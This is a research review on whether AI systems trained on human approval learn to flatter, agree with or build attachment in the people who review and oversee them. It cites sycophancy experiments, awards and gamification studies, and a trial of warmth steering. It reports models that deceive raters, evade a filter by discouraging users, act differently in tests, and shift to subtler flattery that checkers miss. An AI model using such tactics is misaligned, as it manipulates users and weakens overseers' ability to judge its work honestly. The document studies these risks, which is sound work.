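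In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This earned better ratings than admitting an error and was harder for the filter to identify as harmful. Users would probably have discovered a false booking eventually, but they have less reason to suspect anything when they have changed their minds about a trip.

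### What the GPT-4o update adds

OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 GPT-4o update is evidence from a real product. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By OpenAI's account, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished the next day and watched early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

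In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The statement fits the argument well because the update had made users' ratings part of the reward.

It's unclear how much of the change came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was, and OpenAI didn't separate the effects. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that each might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Memory is relevant because it would let a system adapt to a particular person. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

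It is also unclear whether the new GPT-4o changed its users in any lasting way, since they may just have liked the answers. OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour had generally gone well before release, and some expert testers were uneasy about its tone and style, not sycophancy as such. So the update is strong evidence that a developer can select a pleasing model by mistake, but it doesn't show that a model can make its overseers more lenient.

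### Real feedback and real intentions

The obvious objection to the experiment is that language models played the users. Real users get bored or annoyed, and some enjoy being contradicted. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting, but training on real users would have been expensive and might have been unethical. They argue that only a few real users need to behave like the simulated ones for the concern to apply, as the 2% result suggests. That seems right for a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will reward almost anything. The argument is weaker for a team of eight reviewers, because possibly none of them is susceptible.

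A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can lead models to mislead paid human raters into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. These tasks are much closer to code review than therapy is. But the raters misjudged whether answers were correct, and nothing suggests that thanks or a sense of belonging had made them more lenient. The study supports the idea that training can reward misleading a reviewer, but it doesn't show whether training can reward befriending one.

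The experiment is also weak evidence about slow influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve. That is plausible, but their results can't confirm it, and loyalty that builds up over months would depend most on those improvements.

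Another objection is that training can favour a habit without giving the model a plan. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of a plan by giving a trained model a private space to reason before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even in situations the researchers had designed to make this difficult. It often showed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own good, but rarely expressed openly harmful motives.

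Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so this example doesn't establish that the model knowingly manipulates users and believes it is justified. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent, and suggest that the model may have absorbed the excuses it gives to users. The incentive argument holds either way, because training could reward influence that the model doesn't intend.

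The finding complicates one possible safeguard, reading a model's reasoning for signs of hostility, because a developer might find mostly concern for the user. In code review, for example, the model's reasoning might include a note that thanking the engineer will keep her motivated. This could be true, and training could also have favoured this sort of justification because thanks raise approval.

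### Written rules against flattery

Developers know about these incentives, and some have written rules against the behavior they reward. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, also rejects flattery and warns against encouraging engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the user.

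Microsoft published a draft code of its own in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the development of models from 2027. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) says the code forbids models to obscure the record of their actions or hide information from human auditors, and requires them to accept correction and shutdown. A model must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. These requirements apply more directly to how a model selects information than to praise. An agent would break them by leaving a failed test out of its report to an auditor, but might not break them by thanking the auditor warmly.

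There is little evidence that such documents work by themselves. Microsoft isn't yet training models on its draft, so there are no results to judge. It describes the draft as a north star, not a guarantee of present performance. Hennis advises companies to treat the draft as evidence of what Microsoft intends and to test its more specific rules. OpenAI's experience is more informative, because its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update without testing for it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong evaluations. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to refine its training methods to steer models away from the behaviour.

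A rule can affect training if the developer makes it part of the reward. The drift formula shows how this could help and how it could go wrong. In the earlier example, with β at 0.01, suppose instead that 9% of the starting model's replies contain open flattery and 1% contain something subtler, such as giving the reviewer undue credit for the design. Each kind adds 0.04 to approval. An automated checker then subtracts 0.08 for open flattery but misses the subtle kind.

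After training with the checker, open flattery has fallen to 0.1% of replies, but subtle flattery has risen to 38%. The checker has reduced flattery overall, since 86% of replies would have contained some without it, but it has increased the subtle kind, which would otherwise have reached only about 9%. The booking assistant changed in a similar way when the filter stopped its lies but not its discouraging remarks. A better checker would help, and so would giving approval less weight, since that reduces the benefit of every tactic, including those nobody has thought to check for.

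Rules against flattery may also miss other kinds of influence, such as accurate thanks that make an engineer more willing to approve the next change. Developers could leave the verdicts of reviewers who have seen the thanks out of the reward, or collect separate verdicts from people who have seen only the work. Either would be less clumsy than forbidding all thanks.

Passing a test before release is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could avoid flattery when a conversation resembles a sycophancy test and still flatter people elsewhere, whether or not it has anything like a plan to do so. Developers would also need to look at samples from ordinary use, including messages to the people who review the system's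 work.

Commercial pressure can also work against a rule that limits flattery. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when OpenAI's models were too affirming, and complained again when they became cold. A developer that removes flattery may therefore see user satisfaction fall, at least for a while, which would count against the more honest version in the usual comparison between the two.

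## Recognition: praise, awards and points

If praise doesn't change how people respond, training can't teach an AI system to give it. Economists have studied recognition at work for years, often using awards that carry no money and cost almost nothing to give. These awards sometimes change behaviour, but most experiments measured how hard people worked afterwards, not how they judged whoever had recognised them. An overseer also differs from most employees because the praise may come from the system whose work she is about to judge.

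### Awards at work

In *Getting More Work for Nothing?* (2011), Kosfeld and Neckermann hired students to work on a database project with an international non-governmental organisation. They offered some students a congratulatory card for the best performance. The card was purely symbolic, yet the offer raised performance by about 12% on average.

A larger experiment tested an award that people didn't know they were being considered for. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, worked with experienced volunteers on the German-language Wikipedia, which was struggling to keep new editors. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened the latest newcomers to remove vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, then chose 150 of the rest at random. The winners received the "Edelweiss with Star", a small picture and a message on their personal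 discussion page, and their usernames appeared on a public list.

Of the 1,617 winners in the final data, 42% were active again in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 newcomers who did not get the award. The gap was smaller for work on the articles themselves (36% against 32%). The award was only a picture of a flower, but winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. Gallus suspects that early encouragement led to some success on the site, which then encouraged people further.

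The award couldn't have helped anyone's career, because editors mostly use pseudonyms. It also carried little information about merit, because recipients were chosen at random from newcomers who all deserved a small award. The announcement didn't mention the random selection. An AI agent could give every reviewer a similar badge with almost no effort.

A badge from an agent might not have the same effect, though. Gallus distinguishes awards from ordinary praise because awards are public, official and selective, and respected community members had put their names to the Wikipedia award. A thank-you note that an agent attaches to every pull request may be public, but it is neither official nor selective. The Wikipedia result therefore probably overstates the effect of such notes. A monthly prize for the most helpful reviewer would be more like the Wikipedia award.

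Gallus cites earlier work by the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that awards are better than money at creating ties of loyalty and respect between giver and recipient. This is close to the worry about AI systems and their overseers, though the experiment didn't test it. The winners kept contributing to Wikipedia, but Gallus didn't measure whether they also became less critical of the people behind the award.

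#### When awards wear off or backfire

Recognition may matter less when people get it often. *Awards at work* (Cueni, Frey and Neckermann, 2010) studied the call centre of a large international bank and found that award winners later outperformed comparable colleagues who hadn't won. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so the winners may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. A later version, *Awards at Work* (Neckermann, Cueni and Frey, 2012), adds that winners improved even in a part of the job that didn't count towards the award, and that this improvement was substantially larger after a first award than after later ones.

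If praise from an agent works in the same way, the fiftieth thank-you the engineer receives will affect her much less than the first. That would count against the idea that daily praise slowly builds loyalty. It wouldn't rule the idea out, because someone might stop working harder for praise but still be fond of whoever gives it.

Awards can also backfire. In an experiment with 15,329 students in US schools, Robinson and colleagues compared awards announced in advance with surprise awards. Students who received a surprise award for perfect attendance then attended less than similar students who hadn't received one. Announced awards made no difference on average. Gallus describes how recognition could discourage volunteering, since people who learn they have done more than average may decide they have done enough. If an agent tells an engineer that she is the most thorough reviewer on her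 team, she might relax for the same reason and miss more faults, even if she felt no warmth towards the agent.

Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed to workers. They put in more effort when the job seemed meaningful, but recognition then raised their effort less. Safety evaluators who believe their work prevents serious harm may therefore respond less to thanks than paid raters who compare pairs of answers all day. Nobody seems to have tested this with either group.

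### Points, streaks and badges

Gamification means adding parts of games to something that isn't a game, such as work or study. Points reward each completed task, and a streak counts how many days or tasks in a row someone has managed. Badges mark milestones, and a leaderboard ranks people against one another. All of these are forms of recognition that software can give automatically.

A 2020 meta-analysis of experiments on gamified learning, by Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner, found small gains in knowledge, motivation and behaviour, with the gains in knowledge the most dependable. These findings may not apply to reviewers, because people learning a subject usually want to know it, while a reviewer with a long queue may mainly want to finish.

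Employees' attitudes to a game also matter. Ethan Mollick and Nancy Rothbard ran a field experiment with a game for salespeople and found that it improved the mood of those who consented to it, meaning they accepted it as fair and took part willingly, but worsened the mood of those who didn't. A manager who imposes a leaderboard on a team of reviewers might therefore make some of them resent it, and perhaps resent the agent too.

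The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory and wrote about it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators earned a bonus for beating a production target, and they turned this into a game they called "making out". They competed, compared tricks and grew bored or frustrated when the game went badly. Burawoy argued that by playing, they came to accept the rules, including the targets, and that this secured their cooperation more effectively than orders could have. Reviewers who compete to clear a queue might likewise stop asking whether the queue is too long for anyone to review properly.

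#### A hypothetical review tool

A review tool might give one point for every finished review, show each engineer's streak of days with an empty queue, and rank the team every Friday. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of serious faults, and a quick one takes six minutes and catches 20%. A careful reviewer then earns two points an hour and a quick one earns ten. The points reward haste and so favor approval, even though the tool never mentions it, because approving a change is usually faster than explaining what is wrong with it.

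The streak would be a form of influence, because it affects the engineer's decisions but isn't evidence about the code. It wouldn't make the engineer loyal to a particular agent, since the engineer would hurry through every agent's work. A company could also end up with such a tool by accident, if a manager wanted faster reviews and didn't consider which faults would get through.

Some scoring rules could favour the agent under review. If an agent rated its reviewers for helpfulness and the tool turned the ratings into a public score, an engineer who rejected the agent's work might see her score fall. This could happen without the agent intending it, if it had learned to give high ratings to comments that were easy to act on, because a comment like "this whole approach is wrong" is rarely easy to act on.

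Scores could also make it harder to retire a system. An engineer with a 400-day streak and a row of badges in one supplier's tool would lose them if her employer switched to another. If she argued against the switch partly for that reason, she would be defending the system more strongly than the evidence supported, even if she felt no attachment to the agent. Her employer could avoid this by keeping reviewers' records in its own system, where they would survive a change of supplier.

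A tool could equally reward care by giving points for finding faults that later testing confirms, or for approving changes that still work a year later. These rules have the same delay as long-term rewards for agents, and an engineer could still chase many trivial faults instead of one serious one. In a study of Wikipedia awards, Gallus deliberately didn't count edits, because the award might have prompted newcomers to follow the site's advice and save several changes at once, which would have made them look less productive. A count of review comments would be unreliable in the same way.

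### Praise from machines

Research on flattery by computers goes back at least to 1997, when B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published an experiment in which people worked on a task with a computer that praised them. Some believed the praise reflected how well they had done, and others had been told it had nothing to do with their work. Both groups felt better and thought more highly of the computer than people who got neutral feedback. Unlike the workplace experiments, this one had people judge the machine that praised them, which is roughly what an overseer does.

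Du and colleagues attribute such results to people's wish to preserve their self-worth. People readily accept praise that supports a favourable view of themselves, and they often like whoever gave it. But the computers of 1997 could only display prepared messages, whereas a modern chatbot can tell someone that she was right about a problem she has just described and explain why.

#### How often AI systems take the user's side

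In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this newer kind of flattery, which they call social sycophancy: excessive approval of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users this way even while contradicting them. For example, when someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," the chatbot might answer that they did what was right for them.

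The researchers tested 11 models on requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful behaviour. For most of these, they measured the share of clear verdicts that took the user's side:

Endorsement rate = replies that approve / (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

This leaves out neutral replies and ones that only imply approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the 2025 preprint of the same study, explains that human annotators often disagreed about which replies belonged in those groups.

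Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points. For general advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%. That is more than twice the human rate, so the relative increase was well over 49%. The researchers also used 2,000 conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases in which readers had decided against the person asking. The human rate for these was therefore zero, which makes a relative increase impossible to calculate. The models sided with the user in 51% of them, a difference of 51 points. The average of the two differences, 48 and 51 points, is close to the reported 49.

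The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests ran between March and August 2025. Newer models are no better on a related measure. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including some of the leading ones as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, and this imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024.

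#### What approval did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom most readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed either to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable or to treat them as the opposite.

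People who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where the increase in feeling right was 1.5 to 2 points. This makes sense because people have had time to form a view of their real conflicts and are probably harder to persuade about them.

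They also preferred the approving version. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Yet few seem to have noticed any bias. When participants wrote about the conversation afterwards, 7% of those who used the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the disapproving one.

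One of the imagined-conflict experiments separated approval from friendliness. Half of the replies sounded warm and personal, like a message from a close friend, and the others sounded neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt they were or whether they wanted to make amends. In another experiment, people who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more and thought it was better than people who were told that an AI had written it, but the reply changed their view of the conflict no more than it did for the AI group.

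These results offer some reassurance about polite coding agents. If tone does little on its own, "happy to help" probably won't affect an engineer's judgement much. Telling her that she was right may affect it more, and thanking her for a specific comment falls somewhere in between, because it implies that the comment was good.

### An experiment with a more reassuring result

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice makes decisions more extreme. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in shares, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, and the rest after talking to a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

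The ordinary chatbot was plainly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 kinds of decision. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. To find out, the researchers compared

Gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

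"Up" means towards a higher number, such as giving away more money. To put all 30 decisions on the same scale, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's choices varied without a chatbot.

When people decided alone, the gap between those who leaned toward higher choices and those who leaned toward lower ones was 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the first group chose 0.11 lower and the second 0.10 higher, which shrank the gap by about 0.22, or a fifth. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the advice would widen the gap.

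Sycophancy still had an effect. The second chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and after talking to it, people's choices were about as far apart as when they had decided alone. The additional sycophancy had cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Of the three things the researchers measured, the share of supporting considerations best predicted how far people moved, and flattery predicted it least well.

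People didn't want the extra sycophancy either. They found the second chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could easily be chance. The choice of model mattered more, as people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

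### How both results can hold

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What people discussed | Conflicts with other people | 30 decisions, many about money |
| What they compared | Approval and disapproval | No advice, ordinary sycophancy and extra sycophancy |
| What they measured | Opinions and intentions | Decisions, most with real money at stake |
| Effect on judgement | Approval made people surer they were right | Ordinary chats brought opposing choices closer |
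| What people preferred | The approving chatbot | Ordinary sycophancy, by a small margin |

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their figures for the live chats imply average ratings of roughly 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. Without a baseline from people who had talked to nobody, the experiment can't show how much of that difference came from approval raising ratings and how much from disapproval lowering them by making people doubt themselves, though both probably contributed.

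Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who got no advice, so they could see that an ordinary chatbot did more good than harm in their tasks. They also found, as Cheng and colleagues would expect, that people stayed closer to their first leaning when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

The findings about preference are also compatible, because people may much prefer approval to disapproval without wanting an already agreeable chatbot to agree even more. Training on ratings would then stop rewarding extra flattery past a certain point. That point may still be worryingly high, since the flattering GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests.

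Subject matter probably accounts for some of the difference. A quarrel with a sister involves a person's idea of herself in a way that a tax calculation doesn't, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identity is at stake. Code review involves both fact and identity, since whether a function works is a matter of fact, but thanking an engineer for a brilliant catch is a comment on her ability.

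#### Learning to discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people correct for sycophancy because they expect it. A simplified version of their argument goes like this. Suppose an agent's note overstates the quality of its work by an amount b. If the true quality is q, the note describes work of quality q + b. A reviewer who expects an overstatement of b* subtracts it, and so concludes that the quality is

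q + b − b*

If her expectation is right, b and b* cancel out and the flattering note doesn't harm her judgement. Only unexpected exaggeration misleads her. This fits the findings that extra sycophancy had an effect and that people who used AI tools at least weekly benefited more from the ordinary chatbot than less frequent users did. But the second comparison isn't experimental, and frequent users may just be better at getting useful answers.

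Even an engineer who has read hundreds of notes from the same agent has to find out how good the work really was to learn the right value of b*, and some faults take a year to appear. If a new version of the agent has learned from reviewers' verdicts to exaggerate a little more, her old correction will be too small until she notices. Training on approval would tend to favour the exaggeration that reviewers haven't yet learned to expect.

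The argument also covers only her beliefs about the work. She might discount everything the agent writes about its code and still enjoy its thanks, much as people can like a colleague whose estimates they never trust.

### Why more effort isn't more leniency

The awards for students and for Wikipedia editors made people do more work. If thanks from an agent made an engineer review more carefully, most employers would be delighted. Leniency is a separate effect, and the two can occur together. The share of faults that a reviewer reports depends on how many she finds and how many of those she is willing to flag:

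Faults reported = faults present × share found × share of those flagged

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 faults. An engineer finds 60 of them and reports 90% of those, or 54. The agent then starts thanking her, which makes her more diligent, and she finds 67. But she is also reluctant to seem ungrateful, so she reports only 80% of what she finds, which is again about 54. Her manager would see no change in the number of reports, although she now withholds about 13 of the faults she finds, up from six.

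These numbers are invented, but they show why the awards research can't settle the question. A 12% gain in effort is compatible with more leniency, less leniency or no change.

The effect of recognition also depends on who gives it. The organisation behind an award usually wants good work, so someone who wants to repay it will work harder. A reviewer who wants to repay an AI agent could read its code closely or let the code through. Which of these feels like a favour may depend on whether the agent has praised her for catching mistakes or thanked her for a quick approval.

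The studies of praise from machines come closer to showing leniency, since people gave higher marks to the computer or chatbot that had praised or approved of them. Higher marks aren't quite leniency either, because a lenient reviewer sees a fault and lets it go. The people who rated the approving chatbot may have sincerely thought its replies were better, since they had no list of known errors and many presumably believed it when it took their side.

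Research on subordinates who flatter their managers, and on professionals who check AI output, is more directly relevant to that. The experiments so far suggest that the agent's habit of agreeing with the engineer is a bigger risk than its friendly tone. If she is already inclined to approve a change and the agent tells her she has understood the design perfectly, she has a pleasant reason to stop reading.

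## Belonging: shared identity and attachment

An engineer who thinks of a coding agent as part of her team might review its work less strictly, even if it never compliments her. Employers have tried for decades to create this sense of belonging among their staff. Sociologists call this normative control, which means steering people through their identity and beliefs rather than through orders or pay. Research on it shows that a shared identity can change what people do at work, but also that employees often recognize when their employer is trying to create one.

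### Belonging as a way of managing people

The idea goes back to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who in 1961 classified organisations by why their members comply. Prisons rely mostly on force, and inmates obey while resenting it (coercive compliance). Most factories rely on pay, and workers weigh the money against the effort (utilitarian compliance). Churches and political movements rely on shared values, and members follow the rules because they believe in them (normative compliance). Many organisations use more than one of these.

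A coding agent can't punish or pay the engineer overseeing it, although it can save her time. It can more easily produce normative tools. *A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control*, a review of 79 articles, quotes Etzioni's list of these tools: symbolic rewards, marks of esteem and prestige, rituals and norms.

The best-known study of normative control is by Gideon Kunda, who observed and interviewed staff in the engineering division of a large American technology company he called Tech in the 1980s. Tech had grown from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands, and its leaders wanted newcomers to share the founders' belief in hard work and sacrifice. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a summary of Kunda's book by the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists choreographed speeches, trained culture experts and internal publications among the leaders'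 methods. One manager told Kunda that the aim was for people to have the religion without knowing how they had got it.

Tech's engineers were largely free to choose how they worked, but the company rewarded those who used that freedom to work harder. Managers rarely had to order anyone to stay late, because engineers judged themselves and each other by their commitment. *The Significance of Suffering in Organizations* (Gill, 2019) quotes Kunda's finding that people reported intense pressure, an invasion of their private lives and burnout.

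James Barker described self-policing more directly in a 1993 study of a small American manufacturer of circuit boards, which had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. The teams began by agreeing on broad values, such as shipping every order on time. Members came to expect one another to stay late when an order was at risk, and eventually turned these expectations into written rules, including rules about attendance. One worker said he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team could see what he was doing. Barker argued that the teams controlled workers more tightly than the supervisors had, partly because it's hard to object to rules you helped write.

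Barker's teams are a useful comparison for code review, where colleagues can see how fast everyone works and who is holding up a release. Belonging strengthens whatever norm the group already has, so it doesn't always make reviewers more lenient. A reviewer who wants to belong will feel pressure to approve changes if her team takes pride in never delaying a launch, but she will be stricter if it takes pride in never letting a bad change through.

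### Irony and resistance

The sociologist W. Richard Scott writes that employees at Tech were often aware that the company was manipulating them and kept a mental distance from its official ideology, but that the pressure still affected them. His comments appear in an endorsement on Temple University Press's page for the revised edition of Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (2006). An engineer who jokes about an agent's habit of writing "we" could similarly be influenced by it, although the joke is some evidence that she isn't.

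The method often fails in other workplaces. Gill notes that similar combinations of rules and normative control have produced intense commitment in one organisation, mixed feelings in another, superficial compliance in a third and rejection in a fourth. He attributes these differences partly to how well the control fits workers' sense of who they are. On that account, a safety evaluator who sees herself as the person who catches what others miss might dislike an agent that treats her as a teammate. An engineer who helped set up the agent and is known for championing it may welcome being treated that way.

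Managers also undermine their own efforts. Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson (2000), in *Cultural control and the "culture manager"*, mention that the British bank TSB announced about 5,000 redundancies shortly after launching a programme to change its culture. They conclude from earlier research that attempts to reshape shop-floor culture rarely succeed.

The company that Grugulis and colleagues studied was an apparent success. "ConsultancyCo", a software consultancy with about 150 staff, had a full-time culture manager with a budget of £250,000 for things like pub nights, fancy-dress parties and weekends away. She wanted staff to have "a sense of belonging which makes them loyal". In a survey, 89% said they were fully committed to the company. But ConsultancyCo also gave its staff interesting work, good pay and help with qualifications, and the researchers thought that recruitment, pay and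 the design of the work mattered at least as much as the culture. Staff may have been loyal mostly for these other reasons, with the parties adding little.

### How researchers measure identification

Organisational identification is a person's sense of being one with an organisation, so that its successes and failures feel like her own. Phillip Tompkins and George Cheney defined it as wanting, when making a decision, to choose the option that best promotes the organisation's interests as she sees them. Loyalty, as defined earlier, is similar but also requires going beyond what the evidence supports.

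Most studies use questionnaires. The most common one, by Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, has six statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Three of the statements are that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult, that its successes are the respondent's successes, and that the respondent usually says "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The score is the average of the six ratings.

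Identification overlaps with commitment, which is a person's emotional attachment to an organisation she still regards as separate from herself. Michael Riketta combined 96 samples in 2005 and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two. Identification was less closely related to job satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.47 in studies that used the Mael and Ashforth scale. A company that asked its reviewers only whether they were happy with an agent would therefore learn fairly little about whether they identified with it.

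It would be easy to put an agent's name into the six statements. If a reviewer agreed that criticism of the agent felt like a personal insult, her decisions would be worth checking, but her score wouldn't show that she had approved anything she should have rejected.

### The same cues in conversation

Many of the cues managers use to create belonging also appear in AI conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested several of these cues in the month-long trial that Gausen's talk described.

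| Cue | From a manager | From a coding agent | In the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" | "We got it out on time" | "We finally fixed the login bug" | Not tested separately |
| Shared history | Stories about the early days | "This is like the timeout you caught in March" | Half of participants had an AI with memory |
| Self-disclosure | Admitting to a worry over drinks | "I found this one frustrating" | Part of the relationship-seeking style |
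| Investment in the person | Asking how her course is going | "I hope the house move went well" | Part of the relationship-seeking style |

The relationship-seeking style also included humour, a distinct personality and claims of lived experience. An AI system has no early days or house moves of its own, so some of these cues are false claims. Others, such as recalling a bug from March, can be accurate and useful.

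#### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly an AI sought a relationship without changing anything else. They used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and adding it to the activations pushes the model's replies in a particular direction:

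new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one, then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the vector's strength, and they used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was warmest at 1, cold and formal at −1, and unchanged at 0.

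The researchers steered the models instead of instructing them to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a change in manner, such as acting more like a tool, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at strengths beyond those in the trial. In a separate check, 297 people perceived the models as steadily warmer as the steering strength (λ) rose, with little loss of coherence.

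Warmer versions were also more sycophantic, however. On the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a vector strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a wider range of strengths than participants encountered. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from the AI agreeing with people more. This matters because Cheng and colleagues found that approval affected people's judgement when a friendly tone alone did not.

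#### What a month did

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them returned for a survey a month later.

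The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. Every measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Separation distress: sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding: feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
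| Reliance: wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and using what it said | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

These comparisons leave out the unsteered model. A developer who made an ordinary assistant a little warmer might see smaller effects, since people in the cold group were talking to a deliberately distant model. But enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a strength of 0.5, and full strength seemed to put people off.

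People found the warm AI better company but no more useful. This is reassuring for decisions like code review, which is closer to judging usefulness than charm. But sadness at losing an agent and a wish to keep talking to it could both affect the decision to keep or retire it, even if the overseer's opinion of its work hadn't changed. So attachment may be a bigger risk when a company considers retiring a system than when its engineers review a pull request.

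#### Enjoyment fell while attachment grew

In the first session, participants found the warm AI about 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because they had come to find the warm version less engaging (down 0.17 points a session) and the cold one more engaging (up 0.19). If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold version would have caught up about 12 sessions later. Nobody knows whether they would have continued, but an engineer who works with an agent every day might reach that many sessions within two months.

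By contrast, separation distress (sadness about parting from the AI) rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on dependence, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. But attachment didn't deepen in every respect. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, and fell faster with warmer versions.

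Distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. They may have grown attached without noticing, as people often realise what they will miss only when it is about to end. The rise could also partly reflect the loss of a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour. But that loss is less able to explain the difference between the warm and cold groups, because both were losing the same routine and money.

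Individual reactions also differed from the average pattern. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their enjoyment of the AI and their desire for it rose or fell over the month. In the largest group, 45% of participants, both rose. In another 23%, desire rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. Compared with a cold AI, a warm one produced about one extra case of this kind for every 23 people. The grouping counted even very slight trends, so many of these people may have been far from dependent.

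At the end, participants learned that the servers would be shut down and could either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in another study where people had only one session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

#### What had little or no effect

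The share of people who said goodbye didn't differ clearly between the warm and cold versions of the AI, partly because people also said it fairly often to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people evidently wanted a friendly goodbye from a system that wasn't built to give one.

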